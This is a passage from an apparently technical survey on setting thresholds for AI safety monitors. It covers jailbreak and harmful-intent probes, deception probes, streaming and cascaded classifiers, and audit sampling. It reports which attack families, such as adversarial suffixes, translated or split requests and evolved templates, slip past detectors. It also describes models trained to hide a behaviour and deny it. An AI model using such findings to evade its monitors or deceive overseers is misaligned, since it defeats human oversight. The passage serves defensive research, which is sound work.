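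Tehabsim and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied these thresholds to 500 harmless prompts from each of two collections of real users' messages to chatbots, ToxicChat and WildChat. On ToxicChat, depending on the model, MTK flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless prompts, the linear probe 12% to 20%, GradSafe 8% to 30% and HiddenDetect 3% to 10%. On WildChat, the false positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. The 20 combinations include a fifth detector, which uses only how predictable the text is.

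The next table gives the linear probe's results with the Dolly threshold and with thresholds set on ToxicChat to flag 5% or 1% of harmless prompts. Detection is the average over the twelve attack families.

| Model | FPR on ToxicChat, Dolly threshold | FPR on WildChat, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, 5% ToxicChat threshold | Attacks caught, 1% ToxicChat threshold |
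|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 20% | 23% | 95% | 71% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 12% | 17% | 88% | 68% | 42% |
| Mistral | 17% | 26% | 77% | 51% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 16% | 15% | 77% | 40% | 19% |

Dolly prompts scored lower than real users' prompts, so a threshold set to flag 5% of Dolly prompts was too low for real users. This offset is shared by a whole data source rather than specific to one prompt. For the probe and MTK, one likely reason is that their harmless references included other Dolly prompts, which would make new Dolly prompts look especially familiar.

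Chance explains little of the excess. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, a nominal false positive rate of 5% could easily become 9%, but most of the measured rates were higher still. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples of ToxicChat, the false positive rate was lower than with Dolly. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit jailbreak wording changed little, so a few obvious attacks in the supposedly harmless data did not cause the problem either.

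A similar shift occurred in an experiment with agents. Gao used tasks in which outside text tries to hijack an agent, and set thresholds to keep false alarms to at most 10%, with a statistical safety margin. On new tasks, a monitor using activations raised false alarms in 18.7% of cases, and one that also used the text did so in 20.0%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the probability of a rate of 18.7% or higher would have been less than 0.2%.

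A threshold can also become too lenient, which an operator is less likely to notice. In one model update that Shire and Kim tested, from Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2, the share of harmful prompts caught by a probe with an unchanged threshold fell from 74% to 37%, while its AUROC fell by only 0.004. The false positive rate also fell, so an operator who tracked only complaints about needless refusals would have thought the monitor had improved.

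### Attacks that a corrected threshold misses

Setting the threshold on ToxicChat largely fixed the high false positive rate, which for MTK was between 3.2% and 5.4% on held-out ToxicChat prompts. But detection fell, from 97% to 57% on Llama-2, because much of the earlier detection had come from flagging too many prompts of every kind.

The average also hides large differences between attack families. These are some of MTK's results with the corrected threshold:

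| Attack | Model | AUROC | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request with an adversarial suffix (SAA) | Llama-3 | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Request with an adversarial suffix (SAA) | Llama-2 | 0.942 | 11% |
| Request translated into Zulu | Llama-2 | 0.902 | 3% |
| Evolved jailbreak template (AutoDAN) | Mistral | 0.925 | 11% |
| Request split into parts (DrAttack) | Mistral | 0.928 | 12% |
| Jailbreaks collected from real users (IJP) | Llama-2 | 0.981 | 96% |

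If attack and harmless prompts had normally distributed scores with equal spreads, an AUROC of 0.942 would mean catching about 73% of attacks at the 5.4% false positive rate measured on Llama-2. The detector caught 11% because the SAA prompts had nearly identical scores. If every attack had the same score, higher than the scores of 94% of harmless prompts, the AUROC would be 0.94. A threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts would then miss every attack, while one that flags 7% would catch them all. Detection of SAA on Llama-2 changed in almost the same way, rising from 11% to 100% when the false positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%.

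The original SAA prompts all contained the same underlying request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built another 850 from different requests. MTK caught 11% of them on Llama-2 and 0.7% on Llama-3. When they removed only the suffix, MTK caught 94% and 97%, so the suffix had lowered the scores of requests that MTK would otherwise have caught.

Other detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 pairings of an internal detector and a model, the detector caught less than 20% of at least one sizeable attack family, even though its AUROC on that family was at least 0.85. With thresholds set for 1% false positives, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks on average. MTK on Llama-3 had the highest average AUROC, 0.962, but caught only 17%.

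A low detection rate can also mean that the detector ranks prompts badly. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.09 for SAA on Llama-3, so it nearly always scored the attacks as less suspicious than harmless prompts, and no useful threshold could have fixed that. The detector based on predictability caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% setting, because the suffixes are strange strings. But it caught no more than 17% of attacks on average, so it works better alongside an internal detector than in place of one.

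Text classifiers have the same weakness at strict thresholds. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) tested a public safety classifier with nine billion parameters. Its AUROC was 0.94, but it caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false positive rate of 1%. Two ways of fitting a direction to activations had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, yet caught 80% and 71% at that rate. Llorente-Saguer chose the thresholds using the evaluation data, so these results show what a well-placed threshold could achieve but don't test one fixed in advance.

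### The reference data changes what the monitor catches

Since MTK missed SAA, an obvious remedy is to add similar attacks to its references. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful reference prompts with SAA-style prompts and set the threshold again. The results below are averages over three sets of references.

| Model | SAA caught, before | SAA caught, after | Other attacks caught, before | Other attacks caught, after |
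|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4% | 71% | 61% | 56% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 79% | 73% |
| Mistral | 44% | 32% | 47% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 1% | 100% | 56% | 49% |

On three models, the new references greatly improved detection of SAA but somewhat worsened detection of the other eleven families. On Mistral, they worsened detection of all twelve. As a control, the researchers replaced the same 200 references with ordinary harmful prompts, and detection of SAA changed by about eight points at most. The content of the new references therefore caused the large changes.

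The random choice of reference prompts can change the detection rate. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew the references and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. MTK's developers had published results for one random seed per model. Among 50 seeds, theirs had the highest average AUROC for three models and the second highest for the fourth. An operator who changes the references, even to fix a known gap, therefore has to set the threshold again and retest every attack family.

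These experiments counted all attack prompts, including those that would have failed. In a check of 40 completions that an automated judge had labeled harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm. The 89% of SAA prompts that were missed would therefore not necessarily all have produced dangerous answers. But the attackers in these tests didn't know about the detectors, and an attacker who did could probably evade them more often.

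### Counting tokens instead of responses

An operator can also set a threshold in the wrong place by counting false alarms in the wrong unit. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found this problem in a deception probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025). The probe scores every token in a response and averages the scores. Its reported true positive rate was at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

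According to the published method, the researchers gave each harmless response one average score and set the threshold so that 1% of responses exceeded it. The released code instead pooled the token scores from all the harmless responses and set the threshold at their 99th percentile. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the published result only by pooling token scores too. When they set the threshold by response, the true positive rate on a roleplaying test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

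The drop means that the original threshold was too low. Differences in response length can cause this. Suppose there are 100 harmless responses. Of these, 97 have 200 tokens each, and every token scores 0.1. The other three have five tokens each, and their average scores are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The short responses contribute only 15 of the 19,415 tokens, so the 99th percentile of the token scores is 0.1. A threshold just above that flags three of the 100 responses instead of one. To flag only one, the threshold would have to be between 0.7 and 0.8, and the probe would then miss a deceptive response that scores 0.5.

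Pooling can also make a threshold too high. If token scores vary widely within each response, the highest 1% of them will be higher than almost any response's average.

Cooney and colleagues also tested Apollo's method on 13 models they had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it when asked. They set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. Median balanced accuracy (one minus the balanced error) was 0.85 when they prompted the same base models to lie, but 0.52 on the trained models. Median AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75.

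The 0.52 can be explained without a shifted threshold. In the normal model, a score with an AUROC of 0.75 catches so few lies at a 1% false positive rate that its balanced accuracy is about 0.54. The best possible threshold would raise that only to about 0.68, so most of the problem was the weak signal.

### Stopping a response partway

A monitor can also run while the model is writing and stop the response as soon as a token's score crosses the threshold. A long response can contain thousands of tokens, any of which could cause a false alarm, so the operator has to limit the share of acceptable responses in which any token's score crosses the threshold. An alarm on the last token of an unacceptable response classifies it correctly but comes too late to prevent anything.

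In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) measured this timing for a failure with a clear starting point, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. They sampled responses from three open models and marked where each loop began. They then set each monitor's threshold so that at most 5% of healthy responses in a separate validation set would trigger an alarm.

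One rule, included for comparison, raises an alarm only on the last token of a response that reaches the 4,096-token limit. It does not measure repetition and can never give advance warning.

| Model | Monitor | AUROC | Loops detected | First alarm before the loop | Median first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Length rule | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 3,276 tokens after it began |
| Apertus | Linear probe | 0.999 | 100% | 66% | 172 tokens before |
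| Llama | Length rule | 0.999 | 100% | 0% | 2,958 tokens after |
| Llama | Linear probe | 0.999 | 100% | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral | Length rule | 1.000 | 100% | 0% | 3,688 tokens after |
| Mistral | Linear probe | 0.992 | 99% | 26% | 108 tokens after |

The probes and the length rule look equally good by AUROC and detection rate. AUROC doesn't measure how early a warning comes, because it uses the highest score in the response, wherever that occurs. When De Negri and colleagues kept only each response's highest-scoring token, nearly all the early warnings disappeared, but AUROC stayed the same.

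On Mistral, 17% of alarms placed at random with the same 5% limit would come before a loop, so the probe's 26% is only slightly better. Training small additional weights in the model's layers along with the probe raised the probe's figure to as much as 39%, but the median alarm still came after the loop had started. The signs of a coming loop may be weak or absent in Mistral.

Early warning can also fail on new data while the false positive rate stays low, so an operator who checks only false alarms would miss the failure. On prompts from two sources held out of training, every probe raised false alarms on fewer than 1% of healthy responses. But the share of Llama's alarms that came before the loop fell from 59% to 20%, and Mistral's fell from 26% to 12%.

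Some of the warning on Apertus and Llama may come from response length. Loops in these models typically began at points where most healthy responses had already ended, so a long response was itself a sign of trouble. De Negri and colleagues didn't test harmful content, which may be preceded by different signs.

For harmful text, stopping the output soon after the harmful part begins may be enough. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested three streaming monitors on 813 unsafe responses. At a 5% false-alarm limit, the monitors caught 72% to 85% of them, with median delays of 5 to 7 tokens. At a 1% limit, the median delays were 8 to 17 tokens. A system that held back the latest 20 tokens could therefore hide the start of at least half of the unsafe passages it caught.

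How researchers label the training data affects this delay. The paper's monitor, ToRA, was trained on examples in which another model had marked where the unsafe part began. In a small test without those marks, it caught a similar share of responses (85%), but its median delay rose from 5 tokens to 25.

### A probe with a threshold of one in a thousand

Much stricter thresholds can work in some settings. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's defence against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One experiment used a linear probe on the activations of every layer of Claude Sonnet 4, with the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The attack success rate was about 1.4% on a test set of about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get dangerous information out of a model. The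 rate was only slightly lower with a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which costs far more to run.

Absolute labels are part of the explanation, since they constrain the level of the scores. A larger classifier that can give intermediate values labeled each training exchange, though plain yes/no labels worked about as well.

A monitor that scores every token needs to learn where harm begins, but a label for a whole exchange doesn't mark that point. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless sentences and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the scores for the shared opening towards 0.5, because the label is 1 in one exchange and 0 in the other. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the score before the sigmoid. A token with z = −5 gets about 3,000 times less weight than one with z = 3 in the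 same exchange. A low score on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore adds almost nothing to the loss, while a very high score anywhere in a harmless exchange adds a lot.

They also average z over 16 tokens. If one token has a z of 10 and the other 15 have −2, the average is −1.25, so a single high-scoring token doesn't trigger the monitor. Without either technique, more attacks succeeded.

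The data also made the strict threshold easier to meet. The training exchanges were synthetic and based on written rules about what is harmful in these fields. According to *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), the exchanges already included a lot of harmless material from those fields. WildChat is closer to live traffic than Dolly because it consists of real conversations. But few ordinary conversations have anything to do with weapons of mass destruction, so a low flag rate on WildChat is weak evidence that the probe would rarely flag harmless requests from chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless science requests than the separate classifiers did, which resembles the failure on matched requests described earlier.

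In the production version, the probe doesn't refuse anything on its own. It monitors every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a second classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores before the sigmoid:

final score = 0.55 · probe score + 0.45 · classifier score

The combination works well partly because the two make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, their scores were less correlated than those of two separate language-model classifiers.

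During a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or 500 refusals per million exchanges. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have been unacceptable, but running a second check on those exchanges took little enough compute to be practical. In about 1,700 hours of organized attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability and no method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions.

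The 0.05% includes attacks as well as false alarms, so the false positive rate can't be much higher than that. If 100 exchanges per million were harmful and the system caught 90, the other 410 refusals would be mistakes. Precision would be 18%, far better than the 0.9% in the first example, but most refusals would still be wrong.

Some evidence suggests that a threshold set on WildChat also keeps the flag rate low in production. Three other versions of the defence, with thresholds based on a 0.1% flag rate on WildChat, flagged between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. Those versions used fine-tuned language models without a probe, so their results don't show that a probe alone would do equally well.

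False alarms on harmless technical text remain a known weakness of such probes. He et al., who include researchers at Anthropic, attribute it partly to training methods that let a few high-scoring tokens determine the result. They trained probes on the average of the eight most suspicious 16-token windows and added a penalty for isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. At a false positive rate of 1%, this raised the true positive rate by 36% relative to the earlier streaming method. Like Llorente-Saguer, they measured the false positive rate on the test data itself, so it is unclear how a threshold fixed beforehand would have performed.

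### Declining to answer when unsure

Abstention, in which a model declines to answer a question it would probably get wrong, is a milder form of refusal. A monitor's mistakes usually do less harm here than when it blocks tasks to stop attacks, whether it withholds a right answer or misses a wrong one. Wrong answers are also much more common than attacks. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, and a monitor flags half of those and 10% of the right ones, then 56% of the flagged answers are wrong. Withholding them raises the accuracy of the answers the model gives from 80% to 88%.

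A prompt offset can help with abstention. In the earlier example, a model gets one question right 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. A score that only distinguishes between the two questions is enough to decline the second, which raises the accuracy of the answers given from 50% to 90%. Token certainty also distinguishes between questions better than between answers to the same question, so it may suit abstention better than reranking.

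An operator may care mainly about how often the model abstains, which is easier to control than an error rate because measuring it requires no labels. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) set thresholds for a target abstention rate on half of a test set and applied them to the other half. On average, the actual rate was within 1.2 percentage points of the target. But both halves came from the same data, so this doesn't show whether the thresholds would keep the rate near the target on new kinds of questions. A stable abstention rate also doesn't guarantee that the model is declining the right questions.

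Deciding by expected value again requires a calibrated probability. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) studies a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. If p is the model's chance of being right, answering earns p points on average, so the model should answer only if p is greater than t. A model with a 60% chance of being right should answer when t is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.7.

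The open models in the study often failed to follow this rule when the prompt stated it. On up to 40% of questions, one model made decisions that no fixed p could justify, such as abstaining at the lower t and answering at the higher one. Software that compares a stored score with t can't produce this inconsistency. But if answers with a score of 0.6 are right only 40% of the time, the software will always give those answers at t = 0.5, when it should decline.

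## Choosing what to audit or escalate

An auditor who collects a day's outputs before reading any of them doesn't need a threshold. Software sorts the batch by score, and the auditor reads as many from the top as time allows. The score has to rank outputs from different prompts against each other, but its overall level doesn't matter.

### What a weak ranking is worth

In the worked example with prompt offsets (d = 2, W = 1, B = 3), a threshold with a 1% false positive rate caught only 4.5% of bad outputs. Suppose that a batch from this monitor has 100,000 outputs, that 1,000 of them are bad, and that the auditor can read 1,000. A random selection would include about 10 bad outputs. The 1,000 with the highest scores include about 44. This ratio is the lift of the ranking:

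lift = share of failures found / share of outputs reviewed

Here the lift is 4.4% / 1%, or 4.4. It shrinks as the budget grows, because the auditor works down to less suspicious outputs.

| Share reviewed | Failures found, random review | Failures found, ranked by score | Failures found, ranked by score without offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 44 | 321 |
| 5% | 50 | 153 | 617 |
| 10% | 100 | 255 | 752 |

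An operator who blocked the top 1,000 outputs instead of reading them would refuse 956 acceptable ones and still release 956 of the 1,000 bad ones. An auditor who reads the top 1,000 loses only the time spent on the 956 false alarms, and would waste more time reviewing outputs at random.

Offsets still heavily distort the queue, as the last column shows. The average offset among the top 1,000 is about 7.6, so most of the queue comes from the few prompts with very high offsets.

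### Probes and the model's own verdict

Gulati and Wunder measured what a probe adds to a small review. Three open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters solved problems from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics), and each model then judged its own answers. One score was the probability the model assigned to "yes, this is correct". The other came from a probe trained on the model's activations at the same point. An auditor using either score reviews the 5% of answers that look least likely to be correct.

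| Model and problems | Answers that were wrong | Errors found by the model's verdict | Errors found by the probe | Most that any score could find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6% | 26% | 49% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8% | 31% | 40% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 18% | 12% | 23% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18% | 20% | 25% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27% | 16% | 17% | 19% |
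| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49% | 8% | 10% | 10% |

The probe found more errors in every row. Its gains on MATH look small because there were far more errors than reviews. Llama got about half of the MATH problems wrong, so reviewing 5% of its answers could catch only about a tenth of the errors, even with a perfect ranking. Nearly every answer in the probe's queue was wrong, compared with about 79% in the queue based on the verdict.

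For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the verdict had a slightly higher AUROC than the probe (0.873 versus 0.858), but the probe found 40% of errors, compared with 31% for the verdict. Auditors should therefore compare scores at the budget they plan to use.

Users are affected by the errors that remain after the review. If π is the share of answers that are wrong, R the share of errors found and b the share of answers reviewed, then

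error rate among unreviewed answers = π · (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Gemma's error rate on GSM8K is 6.1% before any review. Using the verdict to choose 5% of answers for review leaves an error rate of 4.7% among the rest, while using the probe leaves 3.3%.

The advantage did not carry over to new problems. Gulati and Wunder trained each probe on one set of problems and tested it on the other. In all six cases, its AUROC was lower than that of a probe trained on the same set it was tested on. In five of the six, the transferred probe also ranked answers less well than the model's verdict did. The models' numerical precision and the length limit for answers also differed between the two sets, so the cause is unclear.

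### Errors that output confidence misses

Many auditors can already sort outputs by the model's confidence, which takes no training, so a probe is worth adding only if it finds errors that confidence misses. To find such errors, Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained a probe on Wikipedia text to pick out tokens on which a model's prediction was worse than its confidence would suggest. Most of what ordinary probes detect about prediction errors seems to overlap with confidence. Across 14 models, controlling for confidence and activation size removed an average of 60% of the correlation between probe scores and prediction error.

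Carmichael then applied the probes, without further training, to three chat models' answers to reading comprehension questions, medical exam questions and questions about common misconceptions. The probe and the confidence score each flagged 20% of the answers. Errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9% to 13.4% of all errors in seven of the nine combinations of model and question set, and 6.6% and 4.1% in the other two, both with Phi-3 Mini.

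A monitor that flags answers at random would also catch some errors that confidence misses. Its expected catch is

errors caught only by a random monitor = flag rate × share of errors that confidence misses

In a separate test on next-token prediction with GPT-2, this came to 13.0% of errors at a 20% flag rate, and the probe caught 14.9%. At a 10% flag rate, the figures were 8.1% and 10.8%.

Carmichael did not calculate the random figure for the question sets, but the formula limits what it could be. Qwen 2.5 7B got 40% of the medical questions wrong, so a confidence score that flags 20% of answers can catch at most half of the errors. A random monitor would catch at least another 10% of the errors, and another 16% if confidence were no better than chance. The probe caught another 13.4%, so the result doesn't show that it beat random selection.

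Running both monitors also means reviewing more answers, up to 40% of them if the two lists don't overlap. A fair test would compare using both with using confidence alone at the same number of reviews. Carmichael reports that, at every flag rate, a larger share of the answers flagged by confidence than by the probe were real errors, so confidence is the better choice for an auditor who can use only one. The probe's AUROC was between 0.50 (chance) and 0.57 for fluent false answers that the models gave with high confidence, which are the errors for which an auditor would most want a second signal.

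### A quota can't raise an alarm

An auditor with a fixed quota reads 1,000 outputs a day whether nothing is wrong or a fifth of the batch is bad, so the number of flags contains no information about the failure rate.

The number of failures the auditor finds among those 1,000 is more informative, but it depends on the lift as well as the failure rate. Suppose an update to the model in the worked example causes 1,000 additional failures, all on prompts with an offset of 0. These outputs score 2 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so almost none reach the score of about 7.4 needed to enter the queue. The failure rate doubles from 1% to 2%, but the auditor still finds about 44 failures.

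Reviewing a random sample as well solves this problem. Suppose the auditor reads the top 1,000 outputs and then 1,000 more, chosen at random from the other 99,000. Then

estimated failures = failures in the queue + outputs outside the queue × share of the random sample that is bad

Before the update, the random sample contains about 10 failures, which gives an estimated total of 44 + 99,000 × 0.01 = 1,034 failures, or 1.0%. After the update, it contains about 20, which gives 2,024, or 2.0%. The estimate is right on average even if the ranking is useless, because the auditor has read the whole queue and every output outside it was equally likely to be sampled.

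Reviewing the next 1,000 outputs in the ranking would have found about 32 failures, instead of the 10 expected in a random sample of the same size. The random sample also gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since a sample that should contain 10 failures can easily contain 5 or 15. With only 100 random reviews a day, the auditor would expect one failure a day before the update and two after it, and would need several weeks of samples to notice the change. If 300 random reviews turn up no failures, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

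### Estimating a failure rate with an imperfect score

An uncalibrated score can make this estimate more precise without biasing it. One way is stratified sampling. The auditor divides the outputs into bands by score, reviews a random sample from each band, and weights each band's failure rate by its size:

estimated failure rate = Σ (band's share of all outputs × failure rate in the band's sample)

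The scores only sort outputs into bands, so they don't have to be probabilities. Suppose that 90% of outputs have low scores and 2% of those are bad, while 10% have high scores and half of those are bad. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 50% = 6.8%. With 400 reviews, the split that estimates this rate most precisely is about 286 from the low band and 114 from the high band. The high band gets more than 10% of the reviews because its outputs are harder to predict. This split gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 820 reviews to match it.

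Before relying on such a design, auditors can test it by simulating it on data with known answers. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does this with 8,000 text questions and 1,000 questions that include images. It groups answers by the model's confidence, reveals the correctness of only a sample, and repeats the sampling 5,000 times at five budgets to measure how far the estimates fall from the true values.

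The other way is prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). It combines a small random sample that people have labelled with scores for a much larger set of unlabelled outputs. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimator in a form equivalent to

estimated failure rate = λ · (average score, unlabelled) + average of (label − λ · score), labelled

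A label is 1 for a bad output and 0 for an acceptable one, and λ sets how much the scores count. The first term is an estimate from the scores alone, and the second corrects its error using the labelled outputs.

Suppose a monitor's scores average 0.30 over 9,800 unlabelled outputs. The auditor labels 200 more, chosen at random, whose scores average 0.32, and finds that 24 of them (12%) are bad. With λ = 1, the estimated rate of bad outputs is 0.30 + (0.12 − 0.32) = 0.10. The labelled outputs were scored as slightly more suspicious than the rest, so the estimate falls from 12% to 10%. With λ = 0.5 the estimate is 11%, and with λ = 0 the scores have no effect and the estimate is 12%.

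A relative signal is enough here because adding 0.2 to every score raises both average scores equally and leaves the estimate unchanged. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the scores are biased, because the two λ terms cancel on average. Estimating the failure rate from the scores alone would give 30%. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, the confidence interval computed from uncorrected predictions missed the true value.

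All this depends on labelling a random sample. In the worked example, 4.4% of the outputs at the top of the queue are bad, more than four times the true rate, so an auditor can't treat the labels on those outputs as a random sample.

A score that predicts failure poorly saves few labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the number of labels needed falls by about R², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions explain. With an R² of 0.3, an audit that would need 1,000 labels without the predictions needs about 700.

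When failures are rare, R² can be tiny even if the ranking is useful. In the worked example, the raw score has an R² of 9% (50% without offsets) when half of all outputs are bad, but only 0.4% (3.8% without offsets) when 1% are bad. So although the ranking finds four times as many failures as random review, it would save only about four labels in a thousand when the auditor estimates how common failures are.

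If the auditor trains the predictor on the same labels that correct it, the predictor fits those labels too well and its errors look smaller than they are. In a simulation with 200 labels in *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting, which trains the predictor on some of the labels and corrects it with the others, raised this to 94%. A poor predictor that was fixed in advance made the intervals about 6% wider than labels alone would have, but they still contained the true value 95% of the time. A probe trained on earlier data is also fixed in advance, so a poor one can waste effort but doesn't invalidate the audit.

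### Why escalation tolerates a poorer threshold

Escalation often can't wait for a complete batch, so the operator has to compare each score with a threshold, as a blocking monitor does. But a false alarm only triggers a second check, which usually clears the output:

harmless outputs refused = share escalated × share of those that the second check wrongly confirms

If the first stage escalates 5% of harmless outputs and the second check wrongly confirms 1% of those, the system refuses 0.05% of harmless outputs. If the scores then drift upwards and the first stage escalates 15%, the second check has to review three times as many harmless outputs. Refusals rise to 0.15%, provided the second check is as accurate on the additional cases. A monitor that blocked outputs without a second check would refuse 15% of harmless outputs.

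An output that the first stage lets through never reaches the second check, so the whole system can't catch a larger share of bad outputs than its first stage does. Operators therefore set the first threshold low. In an early two-stage version of Anthropic's defence, Cunningham and colleagues set this threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second classifier.

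The first classifier in that version was a language model that used about a third as much compute as the second. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage used as much compute as about 33 runs of the second classifier, and the second stage added 10 runs, so the first stage made up 77% of the total. The later version replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of exchanges. That lowers the total from about 43 runs to 5.5, in line with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

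Escalation makes it less expensive to set the threshold too low, but a low threshold still saves money only if the score ranks outputs well. In the worked example, the operator has to escalate 74% of acceptable outputs to escalate 90% of bad ones. Without offsets, the operator would have to escalate 24% of acceptable outputs.

### The Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested both stages. They built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because many harmless prompts, such as requests to check code for security holes, look similar. They trained the main probes on about 3,200 examples, none of them long prompts, and kept the best of 100 training runs for each probe design.

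They set each probe's threshold on separate validation data by minimizing a weighted average of its error rates. The share of ordinary prompts flagged had a weight of 50 and the share of attacks missed had a weight of 5, so one percentage point of false alarms counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. For example, a threshold that flags 0.5% of ordinary prompts and misses 12% of attacks has a weighted error of (50 × 0.5 + 5 × 12) / 55, or 1.5%. It would be chosen over a lower threshold that flags 2% and misses 5%, which has a weighted error of 2.3%.

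The validation prompts were short, and Kramár and colleagues kept the thresholds unchanged for the other tests. The rewritten attacks in the table are requests that Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised as stories.

| Classifier | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long prompts missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.1% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% | 48% |
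| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 10% | 88% | 43% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9% | 1% | 36% |
| Rolling attention probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with instructions | 0.3% | 0.7% | 9% | 6% | 21% |

The attention probe did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash on short prompts. On long prompts, at the same threshold, it flagged no harmless prompts but missed 88% of attacks. Training on long prompts solved this problem but made training 22 times as expensive.

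The rolling attention probe solved this problem without training on long prompts. It computes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Although it takes a maximum, it flagged only about 1% of harmless long prompts. Kramár and colleagues chose this design for their further experiments.

They then combined the probe with a language model in a cascade that has two thresholds:

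- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, allow the prompt
- if it is between τ₁ and τ₂, let the language model decide
- if it is at or above τ₂, flag the prompt

To find good thresholds, the method starts by sending every prompt to the language model. It then moves prompts to the probe from either end of the score range, each time choosing the end that adds the least error per call saved. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can make fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone.

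In Kramár and colleagues' main comparison, a cascade that sent 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. They also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model, so almost all of a cascade's cost comes from the prompts it passes on. If those prompts are of average length, one-fiftieth of the cost corresponds to passing on about 2% of prompts, so the 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings.

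The evidence for the cascade's thresholds is weaker than that for the probes' own thresholds. Kramár and colleagues drew the curve of cost against error by trying many thresholds on the test data, and most of the error bars overlap. The results suggest a good pair of thresholds exists, but they don't show that an operator could have chosen it beforehand.

A cascade also can't correct a probe's confident errors. If an attack hidden in a long prompt scores below τ₁, the cascade never sends it to the language model. The cascade therefore still needed a probe whose scores stay reliable in long prompts.

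### Escalating the cases that a second check can fix

The outputs most likely to be wrong are not always the best ones to escalate. Gulati and Wunder tested this by asking the model for five new answers to some GSM8K problems and taking a majority vote. When they did this for every problem, Llama's accuracy rose from 82.5% to 89.5%. The vote corrected 120 wrong answers but replaced 28 right answers with wrong ones.

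They then limited the extra answers to 10% of problems. Using the probe to choose those problems raised Llama's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points more than choosing them at random, and by 1.2 points more than using the model's own verdict. For Gemma, the probe beat random choice by 0.9 points and tied with the verdict. A classifier that used only surface features, such as the length of the answer and the number of digits, beat random choice by 1.2 points for Llama and 0.6 for Gemma, so more than half of the probe's gain over random choice was possible without using activations.

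For Llama, the probe achieved only 26% of the gain over random choice that would come from knowing exactly which answers the vote would fix. If the model gets a problem wrong once, it may get it wrong nearly every time, in which case five more attempts change nothing. An operator who escalates to the same model needs a score that predicts whether the second attempt will help. The likelihood of an error is a much better guide when the operator escalates to a human reviewer who can correct almost any error.

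## Setting a threshold from deployment traffic

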